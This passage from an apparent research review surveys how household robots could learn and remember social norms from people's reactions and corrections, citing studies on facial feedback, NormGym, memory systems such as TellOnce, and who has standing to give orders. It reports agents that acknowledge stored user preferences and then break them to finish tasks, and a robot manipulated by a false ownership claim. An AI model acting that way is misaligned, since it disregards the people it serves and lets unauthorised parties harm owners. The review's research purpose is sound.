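| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
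| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the second covers longer periods. Still, a smile is almost useless for telling whether the robot has made a mistake. A grimace is much better evidence, but people didn't grimace at four out of five errors.

People also reacted to their phones, to passers-by and to one another. Groups talked far more than people on their own, which gave the robot more useful comments but also more irrelevant ones. Some people treated deliberate behaviour, such as the robot's tight grip on the cup, as a mistake. Others reacted when the robot succeeded at a step it had failed before.

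Errors with delayed consequences are especially confusing. Once, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, still made the movements of loading it, and brewed plain water. People often reacted again at later stages of errors like this. A robot that attributed those later reactions to its latest action would learn not to press the brew button, when the mistake was dropping the capsule.

A robot can narrow down the cause of a frown if the reaction recurs. Suppose it clears a plate, Casey's mug and a glass, and somebody frowns. It gives equal probability to four explanations: the plate, the mug, the glass or something unrelated. The next morning it clears the mug along with a bowl and a spoon, which it knows it is allowed to clear, and the same person frowns again. If this person always frowns at a forbidden action and frowns for unrelated reasons on one morning in five, the probability that the mug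 is the problem rises from 25% to 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 63%. If the same thing happens on a third morning, the probability rises to 89%. By then the robot has taken Casey's mug three times, and it still doesn't know whether the rule covers this mug, all mugs or everything Casey owns.

### Learning a task from the faces of people watching

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether a program could use people's faces alone to learn what they want. People use praise and scolding to communicate with a learner, but the researchers did not ask these participants to teach and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

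The 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it drove. The researchers made the taxi switch at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so that participants would have many events to react to.

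Software extracted facial movements and head motion from video of the participants. The researchers then trained a neural network to use these movements to predict which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The network's input included nothing about what the taxi was doing, so it could not learn to associate crashes with low rewards.

To learn the task, the program considered all six ways of matching the three rewards to the three kinds of object. It rated each possible matching m by how well it fitted the faces:

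P(m | faces) ∝ P(m) × the product, over all events, of P(the reward m gives to that event | the face at the time).

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the network uses the watcher's face to assign probabilities of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. Any matching in which parked cars are worth −5 then gains two and a half times as much support as one in which they are worth +6. Weak evidence of this sort can add up over many events.

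The program ranked the three kinds of object significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024) on recordings the researchers had kept out of training. Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi acting at random, and in seven it ended up favouring rewards that would lead to the best behaviour. The network also transferred to a robot arm sorting cans for recycling. When the researchers combined the reactions of everyone who watched the arm, the program's ranking of eight arm movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

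These results show that faces contain usable information, but not much. The six researchers had themselves first tried to rank the disguised objects from the videos. Their average correlation was 0.21, and only one did significantly better than chance.

Cui and colleagues also found that smiles, which several earlier systems had treated as approval, didn't reliably follow either good or bad events. Frowns and nods were more informative. But reactions to losing $1 looked much like reactions to losing $5. This would be a problem for a robot learning norms, because it needs to know how serious a violation is.

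The conditions made it unusually easy to tell what people were reacting to. Participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. Most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event, if people saw it coming, and 3.6 seconds after it. The program also had only three kinds of event to choose from.

The study concerned task rewards, not norms. Its participants frowned because they were losing money, and an outcome can disappoint people without breaking a norm. A housemate may grimace both when the robot drops a spoon and when it takes Casey's mug, but only taking the mug breaks a norm.

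### How accurate are detectors now?

Since 2024, a series of competitions called ERR@HRI has given research teams shared data for detecting robot errors from people's behaviour. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 23 employees talking to a robot well-being coach. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used about 16 hours of conversation with a social robot and a voice assistant, both running on language models. The detectors in both competitions used people's facial, head or body movements and the sound of their voices, and in 2025 they also used what people said.

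*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) uses webcam videos of people's faces. In one set, 45 people watched clips of robots and humans, and most of the clips showed a failure. In the other, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome, and they predicted whether things would end well. Recognising such anticipation would help with prohibitions, because a robot could stop before it touched the mug.

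The organisers published the results of simple detectors for the teams to beat:

| Year | What the detector had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mistakes by the robot coach, such as interrupting | F1 score of 0.54 |
| 2025 | Departures from how the robot was designed to behave | Caught 40%, with about one alarm in six correct |
| 2025 | Users interrupting to correct the robot | Caught 29%, with about one alarm in twelve correct |
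| 2026 | Whether someone was watching a failure | Balanced accuracy of 50.4% |
| 2026 | Whether someone expected a bad outcome | AUC of 0.56 |

An F1 score combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and the 2024 figure averages the F1 scores for mistakes and normal moments. Balanced accuracy gives failures and non-failures equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

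Accuracy is a misleading measure here because robot mistakes are rare. The 2024 detector was right 71% of the time, but one that never reported a mistake would have been right about 83% of the time. The 2025 detector for departures from the robot's design raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions averaging about nine minutes each. That is nearly one a minute, too often for a home robot to stop while clearing a table.

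Teams beat these detectors in both years for which the organisers reported a comparison, 2025 and 2026, but the organisers' papers do not give the winning scores. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, who entered the 2024 competition, struggled with the small dataset, its coarse labels and its few examples of errors.

More data may not be enough, because people don't always show what they think. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people while a robot explained recipes to them. The robot sometimes interrupted them, made irrelevant comments, or said too much or too little. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake, so the researchers knew what each person had noticed.

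The best detector had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The same approach reached 0.78 on short online clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise a clear expression. Seventeen human judges then watched 20 silent clips from the recipe recordings, each showing a single exchange between the robot and a participant. They were right about 56% of the clips, but always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%. The participants had noticed the mistakes but often hadn't shown it, perhaps partly because they could press a button instead.

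In the coffee study, by contrast, nearly every error drew a reaction. But those errors were physical and threatened to spoil somebody's drink, while a clumsy remark about a recipe did the listener no harm. The researchers analysing the coffee videos also knew when each error had happened and could look for a response, whereas a robot has to notice the response and infer the error from it.

Of these studies, the recipe experiment comes closest to studying norms, because people generally expect one another not to interrupt. The ERR@HRI data also include interruptions, but mix them with technical failures. None of the studies tested whether a robot could learn a rule. Janssens and colleagues also describe an earlier detector, based on head and shoulder movements, that worked less well when a robot violated social norms than when it failed technically. Some people hadn't seen the intended violations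 as violations.

Better sensors could help robots detect disapproval. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed people's faces from below with a camera worn around the neck. Their detector beat standard video methods, and it generalised especially well to new data from people in its training data. A home robot sees the same few people every day, so it could learn how each of them looks when annoyed. *RFM-HRI* (2026) covers a more serious setting. It provides recordings of speech, faces, head position and gaze from medical experts and other people using a faulty hospital supply robot.

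Signals from the brain might reveal disapproval that a face hides. Cui and colleagues mention earlier work on learning to play games from people's biomagnetic signals, but that work, too, concerned task performance and not norms. People would also have to wear a sensor at home, and the robot would still have to work out what they disapproved of.

### Privacy and differences between people

A robot that learns from frowns has to watch people's faces all day, including those of guests. The first two ERR@HRI competitions protected privacy by releasing only measurements taken from the recordings, such as facial movements. The third released the videos so that teams could train models on them, but only to researchers who agreed in writing not to pass them on. For the coffee robot, Stiber and colleagues marked the recording area with tape, put up signs and asked for consent before keeping any recordings.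 All of these precautions are hard to apply in a home, where a visitor may be filmed before anyone mentions the robot.

Cui and colleagues warn that somebody could use the same technology to secretly record people's reactions to political messages or advertisements, either to infer their beliefs or to make the messages more persuasive. People who know that a robot learns from their faces could also manipulate it by faking reactions.

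People may express disapproval differently, both across cultures and within one. Cui and colleagues cite research on cultural differences in recognising facial expressions and warn that a system may misread people who are poorly represented in its training data. Their 17 participants were young, and nearly all had some technical knowledge of AI. The coffee robot's users included Chinese speakers, but the researchers collected no background information, so they couldn't compare groups. Researchers therefore don't know how much worse a detector would do in a household unlike those it learned from.

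### When every violation gets a clear mark

Even if a robot could recognise disapproval perfectly and always knew which action had caused it, it would still have to infer the rule. Li and colleagues isolated this step in *NormGym*, a simulated world in which a red X immediately appears on any agent that breaks a norm. Everyone can see the mark, and it is never wrong.

A newcomer enters a community of 6 to 10 agents, counting itself, in a place such as a café or clothing shop. It has its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community follows one hidden norm out of 50, which the researchers made arbitrary so that a language model couldn't rely on familiar customs. The norms fall into four families:

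- *Access* norms limit where agents may go, for example by closing one of the doors to them.
- *Procedure* norms limit how or when they may move, for example by requiring them to alternate between moving and waiting.
- *Coordination* norms set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- *Allocation* norms govern shared things, for example by reserving seats for agents with a certain shirt colour.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it sees where everyone is, what they do and who gets a mark, and it records its guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze that guess and test the newcomer with new starting positions and errands, in the same place and in an unfamiliar one. It passes a test only if it completes its errands without breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer that ignores it always fails.

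The table gives the percentage of tests passed in the familiar place:

| Learner | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

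Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands when violations didn't count, so most of its failures came from breaking the norm. Its pass rate fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, to 51.3%, which suggests that what it had learned wasn't tied to one floor plan. Four smaller language models passed less than 4% of tests. Two conventional reinforcement learners, trained on each norm for a million steps with a penalty for every violation, passed 8.0% and 12.7%.

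Fifty people each tried two norms from a random half of the 50 norms, and the human figure includes only the best result for each norm. It is evidence that people can solve most of the tests, but not that a typical person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after they saw another agent get a mark, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps it saw 173 moves break this rule without a penalty, but it dropped the rule only after getting a mark itself. Most human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on others' behaviour and their own violations. A household robot with the models' weakness might have to take Casey's mug before it learned to leave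 it alone, even if it had already seen a guest get a frown for taking it.

Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its pass rate from 0.0% to 13.7%, while the other kinds of training they tried left it below 4%. The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching other agents. A larger model might gain more, but the researchers didn't test one.

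Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm cut its failures from 56.0% of tests to 9.3%. Stating the norm was therefore far more effective than marking every breach, even though the marks were perfect. At home, people's reactions are late, ambiguous and sometimes invisible, so a robot would have even more trouble learning from them.

However, the gap may not be the same size in a home. The norms in *NormGym* are arbitrary, never change and apply to scripted agents on a grid. In a home, a language model can guess from general knowledge that people dislike losing their mugs, so one frown might be enough to make it apply that knowledge. The comparison also gave the model the exact rule, whereas people's spoken rules are less precise.

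A household robot could still use a frown as a reason to stop and ask. Janssens and colleagues recommend designing conversations so that robots prompt people for feedback where they need it. If the robot paused with its gripper near the mug and asked, "Should I leave this one?", it wouldn't need to interpret the frown, and the housemate could answer with the rule.

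## Do language-model robots keep the corrections they are given?

Suppose the robot pauses over the mug, asks, and hears "Yes, leave it, that's Casey's." A robot that plans with a language model can easily use a rule given in words, but it may soon forget it. Talking to a language model doesn't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. What a person says affects the model's behaviour only while the words are in its *context*, the text and images it reads before each output. The correction is lost when the robot starts a new task with a fresh context, or when newer text pushes the old text out.

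*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that responds to corrections during a task. Its upper model reads the camera images and the person's words, then picks a short command such as "grasp the cup", which a lower model turns into movement. The upper model chooses again every second, and immediately when somebody speaks. A person can therefore interrupt with "that's not trash", and the robot can use the images to work out what "that" is. To get enough examples of such interruptions, the researchers cut recordings of remotely operated robots into skills lasting one to three seconds and had another model invent remarks that could have prompted each skill.

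The upper model bases its choice on the current images and prompt. After the robot obeys an interjection such as "leave it alone", the person can signal that it may return to its previous command. Shi and colleagues don't describe any memory that would carry the interjection into a later task. If a home robot used only this design, it would leave Casey's mug alone at breakfast when told to, but could reach for it again at lunch.

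### What a robot needs in order to remember

Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, identified this problem early. They noted that robots using language models handled corrections temporarily and lost them when new interactions overwrote the context. The remedy they and later researchers developed leaves the model's weights alone. The robot writes the lesson down somewhere else and puts it back into the context when it needs it. For a household rule, that takes six steps:

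1. Decide whether the remark is meant to last. "Not yet, I'm still eating" is about this breakfast, while "That's Casey's" will still be true tomorrow.
2. Rewrite the remark as a rule that makes sense without the scene, such as "Don't pick up Casey's blue mug."
3. Record the rule's scope and exceptions.
4. Merge it with earlier rules, which it may repeat, narrow or replace.
5. Retrieve it when a later task calls for it.
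6. Check that the robot's action complies.

When someone interrupts a robot running DROC, a system built by Zha and colleagues, a language model classifies the correction as being about the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). Afterwards, DROC summarises whatever could be useful again and saves it under the name of the task. It can retrieve the user's preferences and the robot's limits, such as having only one arm, for any task. It retrieves other lessons only if the new task sounds similar and the objects look similar. Appearance matters because two drawers with the same description can need different grips if one has a bar for a handle and the other a knob.

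The researchers tested this with seven pairs of tasks on a real robot arm. In one pair, the robot put away scissors and learned that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer, then had to clean a table. On tasks that depended on preferences, DROC needed an average of 0.5 corrections the second time, compared with 1 for a version that only looked up old plans. On common-sense tasks, it needed none, compared with 1.5. The researchers ran only three trials of each pair, and most of what the robot learned was task skill. The stationery rule comes closest to a household norm, but it is one person's preference.

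*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) addressed the second step, deriving a rule from particular cases. Users typed a few examples of where things go. If yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and black shirts go in the closet, the language model might summarize this as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then used that summary to place new objects.

Across 96 test scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2% of objects that were not in the examples. It scored 78.5% when it went straight from the examples to the answers, so writing the rule down first helped. Summaries written by people raised the score to 97.5%. An older model scored only 75.7%, partly because it tended to list the example objects instead of finding what they had in common. A robot that did this would store a rule about one mug but nothing about Casey. Wu and colleagues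 also tested a physical robot, which put away 85.0% of objects correctly. This study, too, dealt with personal preferences, which users supplied as examples rather than corrections.

### Turning complaints into general guidance

Corrections from several people accumulate quickly. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system called MEMO to condense them. When a robot arm fails at a step and a person explains why, a language model paraphrases the explanation and removes details too specific to the task. It also looks for a broader lesson, so "you hit the table while you were moving" may become guidance to keep the arm at a safe height above the table.

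MEMO files broad lessons under a key shared by all tasks. It files specific ones under the action and objects involved, and scores each against the robot's next step:

score = (λ₁ × similarity of the actions + λ₂ × similarity of the objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The similarities compare meanings, with 1 for a perfect match, and the two λs set how much each comparison counts. Suppose they count equally, and the robot has filed "leave Casey's things alone" under "pick up" and "mug". The rule scores 1 when the robot is about to pick up a mug, but if the similarity between "book" and "mug" is 0.1, it scores only (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55 when the robot is about to pick up a book. Advice about gripping books could easily score higher, and the robot might take Casey's book without retrieving the rule that forbids it. Filing the rule with the broad lessons should prevent this, because retrieving it would no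 longer depend on the object.

Another problem is that after fifty remarks about opening doors, some will repeat others and some will conflict. MEMO therefore runs a background process that groups entries with the same key and has a language model condense each group. Whenever the robot completes a step, it saves a general version of the code it used, and the condensing process resolves conflicts by dropping feedback that disagrees with that code.

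Twenty people supplied 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks. On five new simulated tasks, without further help, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method. Condensing the stored feedback helped especially with pouring from a can, raising success from 40% to 100%. Without condensing, the robot sometimes retrieved advice that had nothing to do with pouring.

The researchers then used the same store on a real arm, with five attempts at each task and up to five new corrections per attempt:

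| Method | Success | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without condensing | 84% | 2.2 |
| A version of DROC given the same feedback | 60% | 2.76 |
| π0.5, a model trained on demonstrations | 12% | none |

Here condensing led to only one more success in 25 attempts, though people had to make fewer corrections. A person who is present can make up for a badly organised memory by correcting the robot again.

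All these tasks tested skill, and some of MEMO's methods would be risky for norms. Code that opens a door is good evidence about how to open doors, but code that clears a whole table also counts as successful, even if it takes Casey's mug while nobody is looking. The condensing process could then drop "leave Casey's mug" because it conflicts with a successful program. The paraphrasing step might remove Casey's name as too specific, although the norm depends on it. Pooling everyone's advice makes sense for opening doors, but people in one house may be entitled to set different rules.

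### Loading every lesson each time

A robot can avoid retrieving the wrong lesson by reading every lesson it has stored. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes a program for each task. When the program fails, a person says what went wrong. The model turns the correction into a "skill", a short text file that may include sample code, and loads every skill before it writes another program.

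The rewriting can extend a correction well beyond what the person said. In one example, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, not to let go while the box was high enough to fall, and not to finish while still holding it. The resulting skill covers any object and any surface whose height is uncertain. The robot lowers the object until it meets a resistance of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The skill also includes a recommendation to check the result with the camera, which the person hadn't mentioned.

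Broadening the rule was sensible here because boxes and cups fall for the same reason. Extending a rule about Casey's mug to everybody's belongings might be wrong, and the model would have no physical law to guide it. But people can read the file and change it, which they may need to do because the library would keep false corrections along with true ones.

Six people tested whether the skills carried over to a new task. Each first corrected the robot as it placed a cup upright on a table, then had it stand a pasta box on a shelf. On the second task, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when it started with an empty library and 0.83 when it had the skills from the first session, in which case three people didn't have to correct it at all. In a separate comparison with no corrections on the second task, the robot succeeded for four of the six people with the skills and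 for none without them.

The robot then failed for two people, both of whom were among the three who had given only one correction on the first task. Chen and colleagues point out that when a grasp happens to succeed, nobody corrects it, so the library contains nothing to prevent a later failure. Six people are too few to establish how many corrections a robot needs, but the library would have the same gap for any norm the robot has never happened to break.

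This was another test of skill. Reading the whole library is practical only while the library is short. Christie and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform worse as their input grows, which is why MEMO retrieves only some of its entries.

### Telling a lasting rule from a passing request

MEMO and ARCHITECT can keep nearly every correction, because advice about grasping a handle will probably be useful again. But people in a kitchen also say many things that they don't want a robot to remember. The most careful work on this problem comes from software. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory for coding agents, which are language models that write and edit programs for a user.

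TellOnce distinguishes "be detailed this time", which leaves the stored rules alone, from "from now on, be more detailed", which changes them. It first checks whether a message might contain a lasting lesson, erring towards yes in unclear cases. Then it uses the recent conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to. Every rule it proposes must rest on exact quotations from the user. The rest of the conversation can clarify the quoted words but can't add requirements. If the meaning or scope is still unclear, TellOnce doesn't create a rule.

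TellOnce next compares the proposal with the rules it already has, and may reuse, revise, replace or add to them. It keeps exceptions attached to the rules they modify, and removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. If Casey snapped "Don't move my things!" a second time, TellOnce would therefore probably keep the exception for the dishwasher, whereas the logic developed by Olson and colleagues would cancel it.

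Tying rules to the user's words protects against overly broad rules, but it could also keep a household robot from remembering corrections. A user who says "Don't, that's Casey's!" doesn't specify how long the ban lasts or what else it covers, so a robot that followed TellOnce's policy strictly might store nothing. It would do better to save a narrow rule about Casey's mug and ask about the rest later.

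Zhou and colleagues tested several of the steps separately:

| What the system had to do | Successes |
|---|---|
| Ignore an instruction meant only for the current task | 48 of 48 |
| Hold back when it was unclear what should trigger the rule | 24 of 24 |
| Accept an instruction meant to last | 113 of 120 |
| Record a lasting instruction with its meaning, scope and trigger intact | 105 of 120 |
| Make the right change to the right existing rule | 13 of 16 |

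The researchers worded the instructions behind the first four rows to vary in how long they should last and where they applied. Real remarks are often less clear, so the perfect scores in the first two rows probably overstate how well the system works.

TellOnce retrieved rules less accurately as its library grew. With 47 rules, it selected 93.3% of those that applied to a task, and 84.8% of its selections were relevant. With 497 rules, those figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. If recording and retrieval fail independently, the chance that the system faithfully records a lasting instruction and later selects it is roughly 82% with the small library (0.875 × 0.933) and 70% with the large one. The robot would then still have to follow the instruction. A home robot in service for years could easily collect several hundred rules.

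### When the robot has the rule but does not follow it

To measure how often agents obey rules they have in front of them, Zhou and colleagues collected corrections that one user had given coding agents over about two months. They built 19 new tasks around preferences such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
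|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a general memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit criteria and a checker | 70.1% |

Even with the right rules in the context, the agents failed to follow nearly half of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't carry it out. Others recognised the preference but ranked it below finishing the job, as a robot clearing the table might do with a preference about Casey's mug.

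In a larger test, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze the memories and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. This is how often GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference when answering a question or completing a step:

| Memory | Office-style tasks (ClawArena) | Travel planning (MemoryArena) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.2% |
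| Mem0 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| Selected rules, as text | 55.5% | 14.1% |
| Selected rules, with checks and revisions | 39.2% | 12.6% |

Text alone was nearly enough for travel planning. The checks helped much more on ClawArena, but the agent still broke a preference about 40% of the time. Scores on the tasks themselves barely changed, so following the rules did not make the agent much worse at its work.

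These were working preferences, and simulated users taught most of them. Stating the norm had a stronger effect in *NormGym*, though it didn't work every time. None of the memory experiments described here tested whether a robot that had stored a social norm from a correction still followed it on another day.

TellOnce's checks would need changes before they could keep a robot from touching someone's mug. The system can check an action before it happens, a file after the agent has produced it, or a reply before the user sees it. A rule against touching something needs the first kind of check, because a robot can't undo a touch. If there isn't enough evidence, TellOnce returns "unknown" and lets the agent continue. That is reasonable for a rule about document layout, but a robot that can't tell whose mug it is reaching for should stop and ask.

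Some rules are also hard to check automatically. In one test of 31 rules, the researchers judged that 19 could not be reliably checked from what the system could observe. TellOnce built fully working checks for 8 of the other 12. TellOnce also gives the user's latest instruction priority over stored rules, so in a shared home, a guest who said "Clear everything" could override Casey's stored rules without knowing it.

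### When the controller cannot use the words

A robot with a learned controller can fail even if its language model has understood the rule, because a different model moves the arm. *RoboThink* tests what happens when that model receives feedback in words. The researchers added a small unknown push to every movement of a simulated arm. A reasoning agent watched, worked out the direction of the push and wrote advice such as "push right, slightly".

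Adding this advice to the controller's instruction lowered its success rate from 42% to 16% when the push varied between episodes, and from 96% to 84% when there was no push. The controller changed its movement when it received feedback, but it made the same change when the feedback described the opposite error. It had learned to follow task instructions, and its training had not taught it what feedback about errors meant.

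The researchers fixed this by training the controller on the same situations with different feedback and correspondingly different movements. The controller could then no longer predict the right movement from the scene alone, so it had to use the feedback. They also sent the feedback only to the part of the controller that produces movement, because the feedback disturbed the part that predicts how the scene will change. Success under the varying push rose to 84%. Without any push it was 89%, below the original 96%, because the agent sometimes raised false alarms.

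This evidence concerns small movement errors in simulation, not prohibitions. Still, if adding "leave Casey's mug alone" to a controller's instruction changes its behaviour, that may not mean the controller has understood the sentence. A fair test would also include the opposite sentence.

Another way around the problem is to translate the sentence into a movement. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watched a failed attempt and wrote a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converted the correction into a short nudge, which the robot added to the controller's movements.

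The researchers first sorted the failures of two controllers on 90 simulated tasks to see which ones a nudge could reach:

| What went wrong | Share of failing instructions, by controller |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood a description such as "the middle bowl" | 47% and 50% |
| Picked the wrong object although the instruction named it | 25% and 22% |
| Reached the right target but moved too far or too weakly | 23% and 22% |
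| Completed one step and abandoned the next | 5% and 7% |

This sort of correction fits only the third kind of failure. On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, one sentence per run raised success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed every time, with or without a correction. A nudge can't express "the other bowl", so it couldn't express "not that mug" either. Kwon and colleagues note that controllers trained to follow spoken coaching, including Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7, can change their target or plan in response to a remark. A robot can do this without remembering the reason for the change, though.

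The robot in the one-sentence study reuses its correction only by replaying the same nudge. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it learns nothing and that every new task needs a new sentence. When they applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 attempts that had failed but caused 8 of the 41 that had succeeded to fail. Even a correction of a few centimetres therefore needs to be stored with a condition for when to use it.

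In a two-level design like Hi Robot's, the commands passed between the levels may be a better place to enforce a household norm. The upper model has to issue a short command, such as "pick up the mug", before the arm moves. Separate software could check each command against the stored rules and block the ones they forbid, much as DIARC checks its prohibitions before acting. The controller would then not need to process instructions containing "don't". It can still pick up the wrong object, though, such as Casey's mug when the permitted command was "pick up the plate".

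## Whose corrections should a robot accept?

A robot that protects people's belongings usually has to rely solely on what people say about who owns what. In the demonstration video by Tan and colleagues, the Baxter robot refuses a second user's order to throw away an object that it believes belongs to the first user. When the second user then claims to be the object's only owner and repeats the order, the robot obeys.

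The scene shows that the robot can tie a norm to a particular owner and refuse an order that breaks it. But the norm is easy to get around, because the robot checks orders against rules that depend on ownership records, and it lets anyone change those records. A visitor could get the robot to put Casey's mug in the bin by first claiming to own it.

The same system can respond more safely by recording both people as joint owners, which it does when two people claim an object and neither rules out the other. A rule protecting the first user's things should then still apply. The second user got past the rule by claiming sole ownership. A robot can't demand proof every time, since most people who say "that's mine" are telling the truth. But throwing something away because of a false claim does far more harm than leaving it alone, and the robot could have asked the first user beforehand.

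If someone tells a household robot "You can throw that mug out", there are four ways in which the robot could go wrong by believing it:

- *The speaker has no standing*, meaning no right to set that rule. A visitor gives away a mug that belongs to Casey.
- *Two people with standing disagree.* Casey and Blake bought the mug together, and only Blake wants to get rid of it.
- *The speaker is honest but mistaken.* A housemate thinks this is the spare mug.
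- *The speaker means harm.* Somebody wants to upset Casey, or to teach the robot that other people's belongings don't matter.

All of these people may use the same words, so the robot needs more than the sentence to tell them apart.

### What gives someone standing

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five conditions for accepting a directive. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, be obliged by its social role to do it, and break no norm by doing it. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* explains the social role condition as whether the robot believes the speaker has the authority to give the order.

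In two of Briggs and colleagues' examples, a robot obeys someone who lacks the standing to make the request. A stranger in the street says "Please follow me", and the robot goes along. In a care home, a resident asks the robot for help in her room, and it leaves the common area where it was supposed to stay available. The stranger has no claim on the robot at all, while the resident has one that doesn't cover this request at this moment. The robot therefore has to judge standing for each request, not just for each person.

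In another example, a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Briggs and colleagues say that if the contractor had named the fence, the robot could have taken the order to imply the neighbour's consent. But the contractor may never have spoken to the neighbour. A robot that accepts the order as evidence of consent makes the same mistake as the Baxter, because it lets the person who wants the object decide whether taking it is allowed.

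In a workplace, designers can write down people's roles. In *CATWAY* (2026), the specifications for a factory production cell and a mobile robot list the kinds of people present, their authority, and ten safety rules. Homes rarely have such a list, and who has authority depends on what is being decided. Casey's parents may decide when the table gets cleared, while Casey decides what happens to the mug.

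Expertise is another reason for a robot to accept someone's corrections. Argall and Murphey, in *Computable Trust in Human Instruction*, propose that a robot keep a trust score for each person who physically guides its movements. The score would depend on whether the person's corrections leave the robot stable and, where the robot can calculate the best correction, how close they come to it. In the simplest version, the score is a running average. The robot would use the score to decide whether to learn from a correction and whether to hand over control during one.

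This is a proposal without experiments, and it suits movement better than norms. A robot can calculate whether a push would make it fall over, but not whether a household rule is right. The score also shouldn't carry over from one subject to another. Casey may be bad at guiding a robot arm and still be the best authority on Casey's mug. Children similarly prefer to learn games from people who have been reliable before.

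People can also have standing because an action affects them. *RobotValues* (2026), which tests household robots in situations where human values conflict, requires each scene's list of stakeholders to include everyone the decision materially affects, but not people who merely appear in the household's background. On this view, a guest with a nut allergy may forbid the robot to put nuts in the guest's food, even though the guest owns nothing in the house and has no say over its other rules.

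A speaker's authority should matter less when they tell a robot to stop. If a passer-by shouts "Don't!", a robot that pauses loses a few seconds, while one that first checks the passer-by's authority may hit something. Permissions and lasting rules deserve more scrutiny, because a permission can lead to harm and a rule can change the robot's behaviour for months. So the robot could obey a visitor's "Don't touch that" at once, but wait for someone in the household to confirm it before storing it as a rule. Otherwise a mischievous visitor could add rules that stop the robot from touching anything.

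### Whom people think a robot should obey

People's views on whose corrections a robot should accept depend partly on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports an online poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative with 325 responses. One question was about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. Another was about Jack, a severely obese man recovering from a stroke, who asks his care robot for junk food.

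In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who wanted the robot to always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" when someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly.

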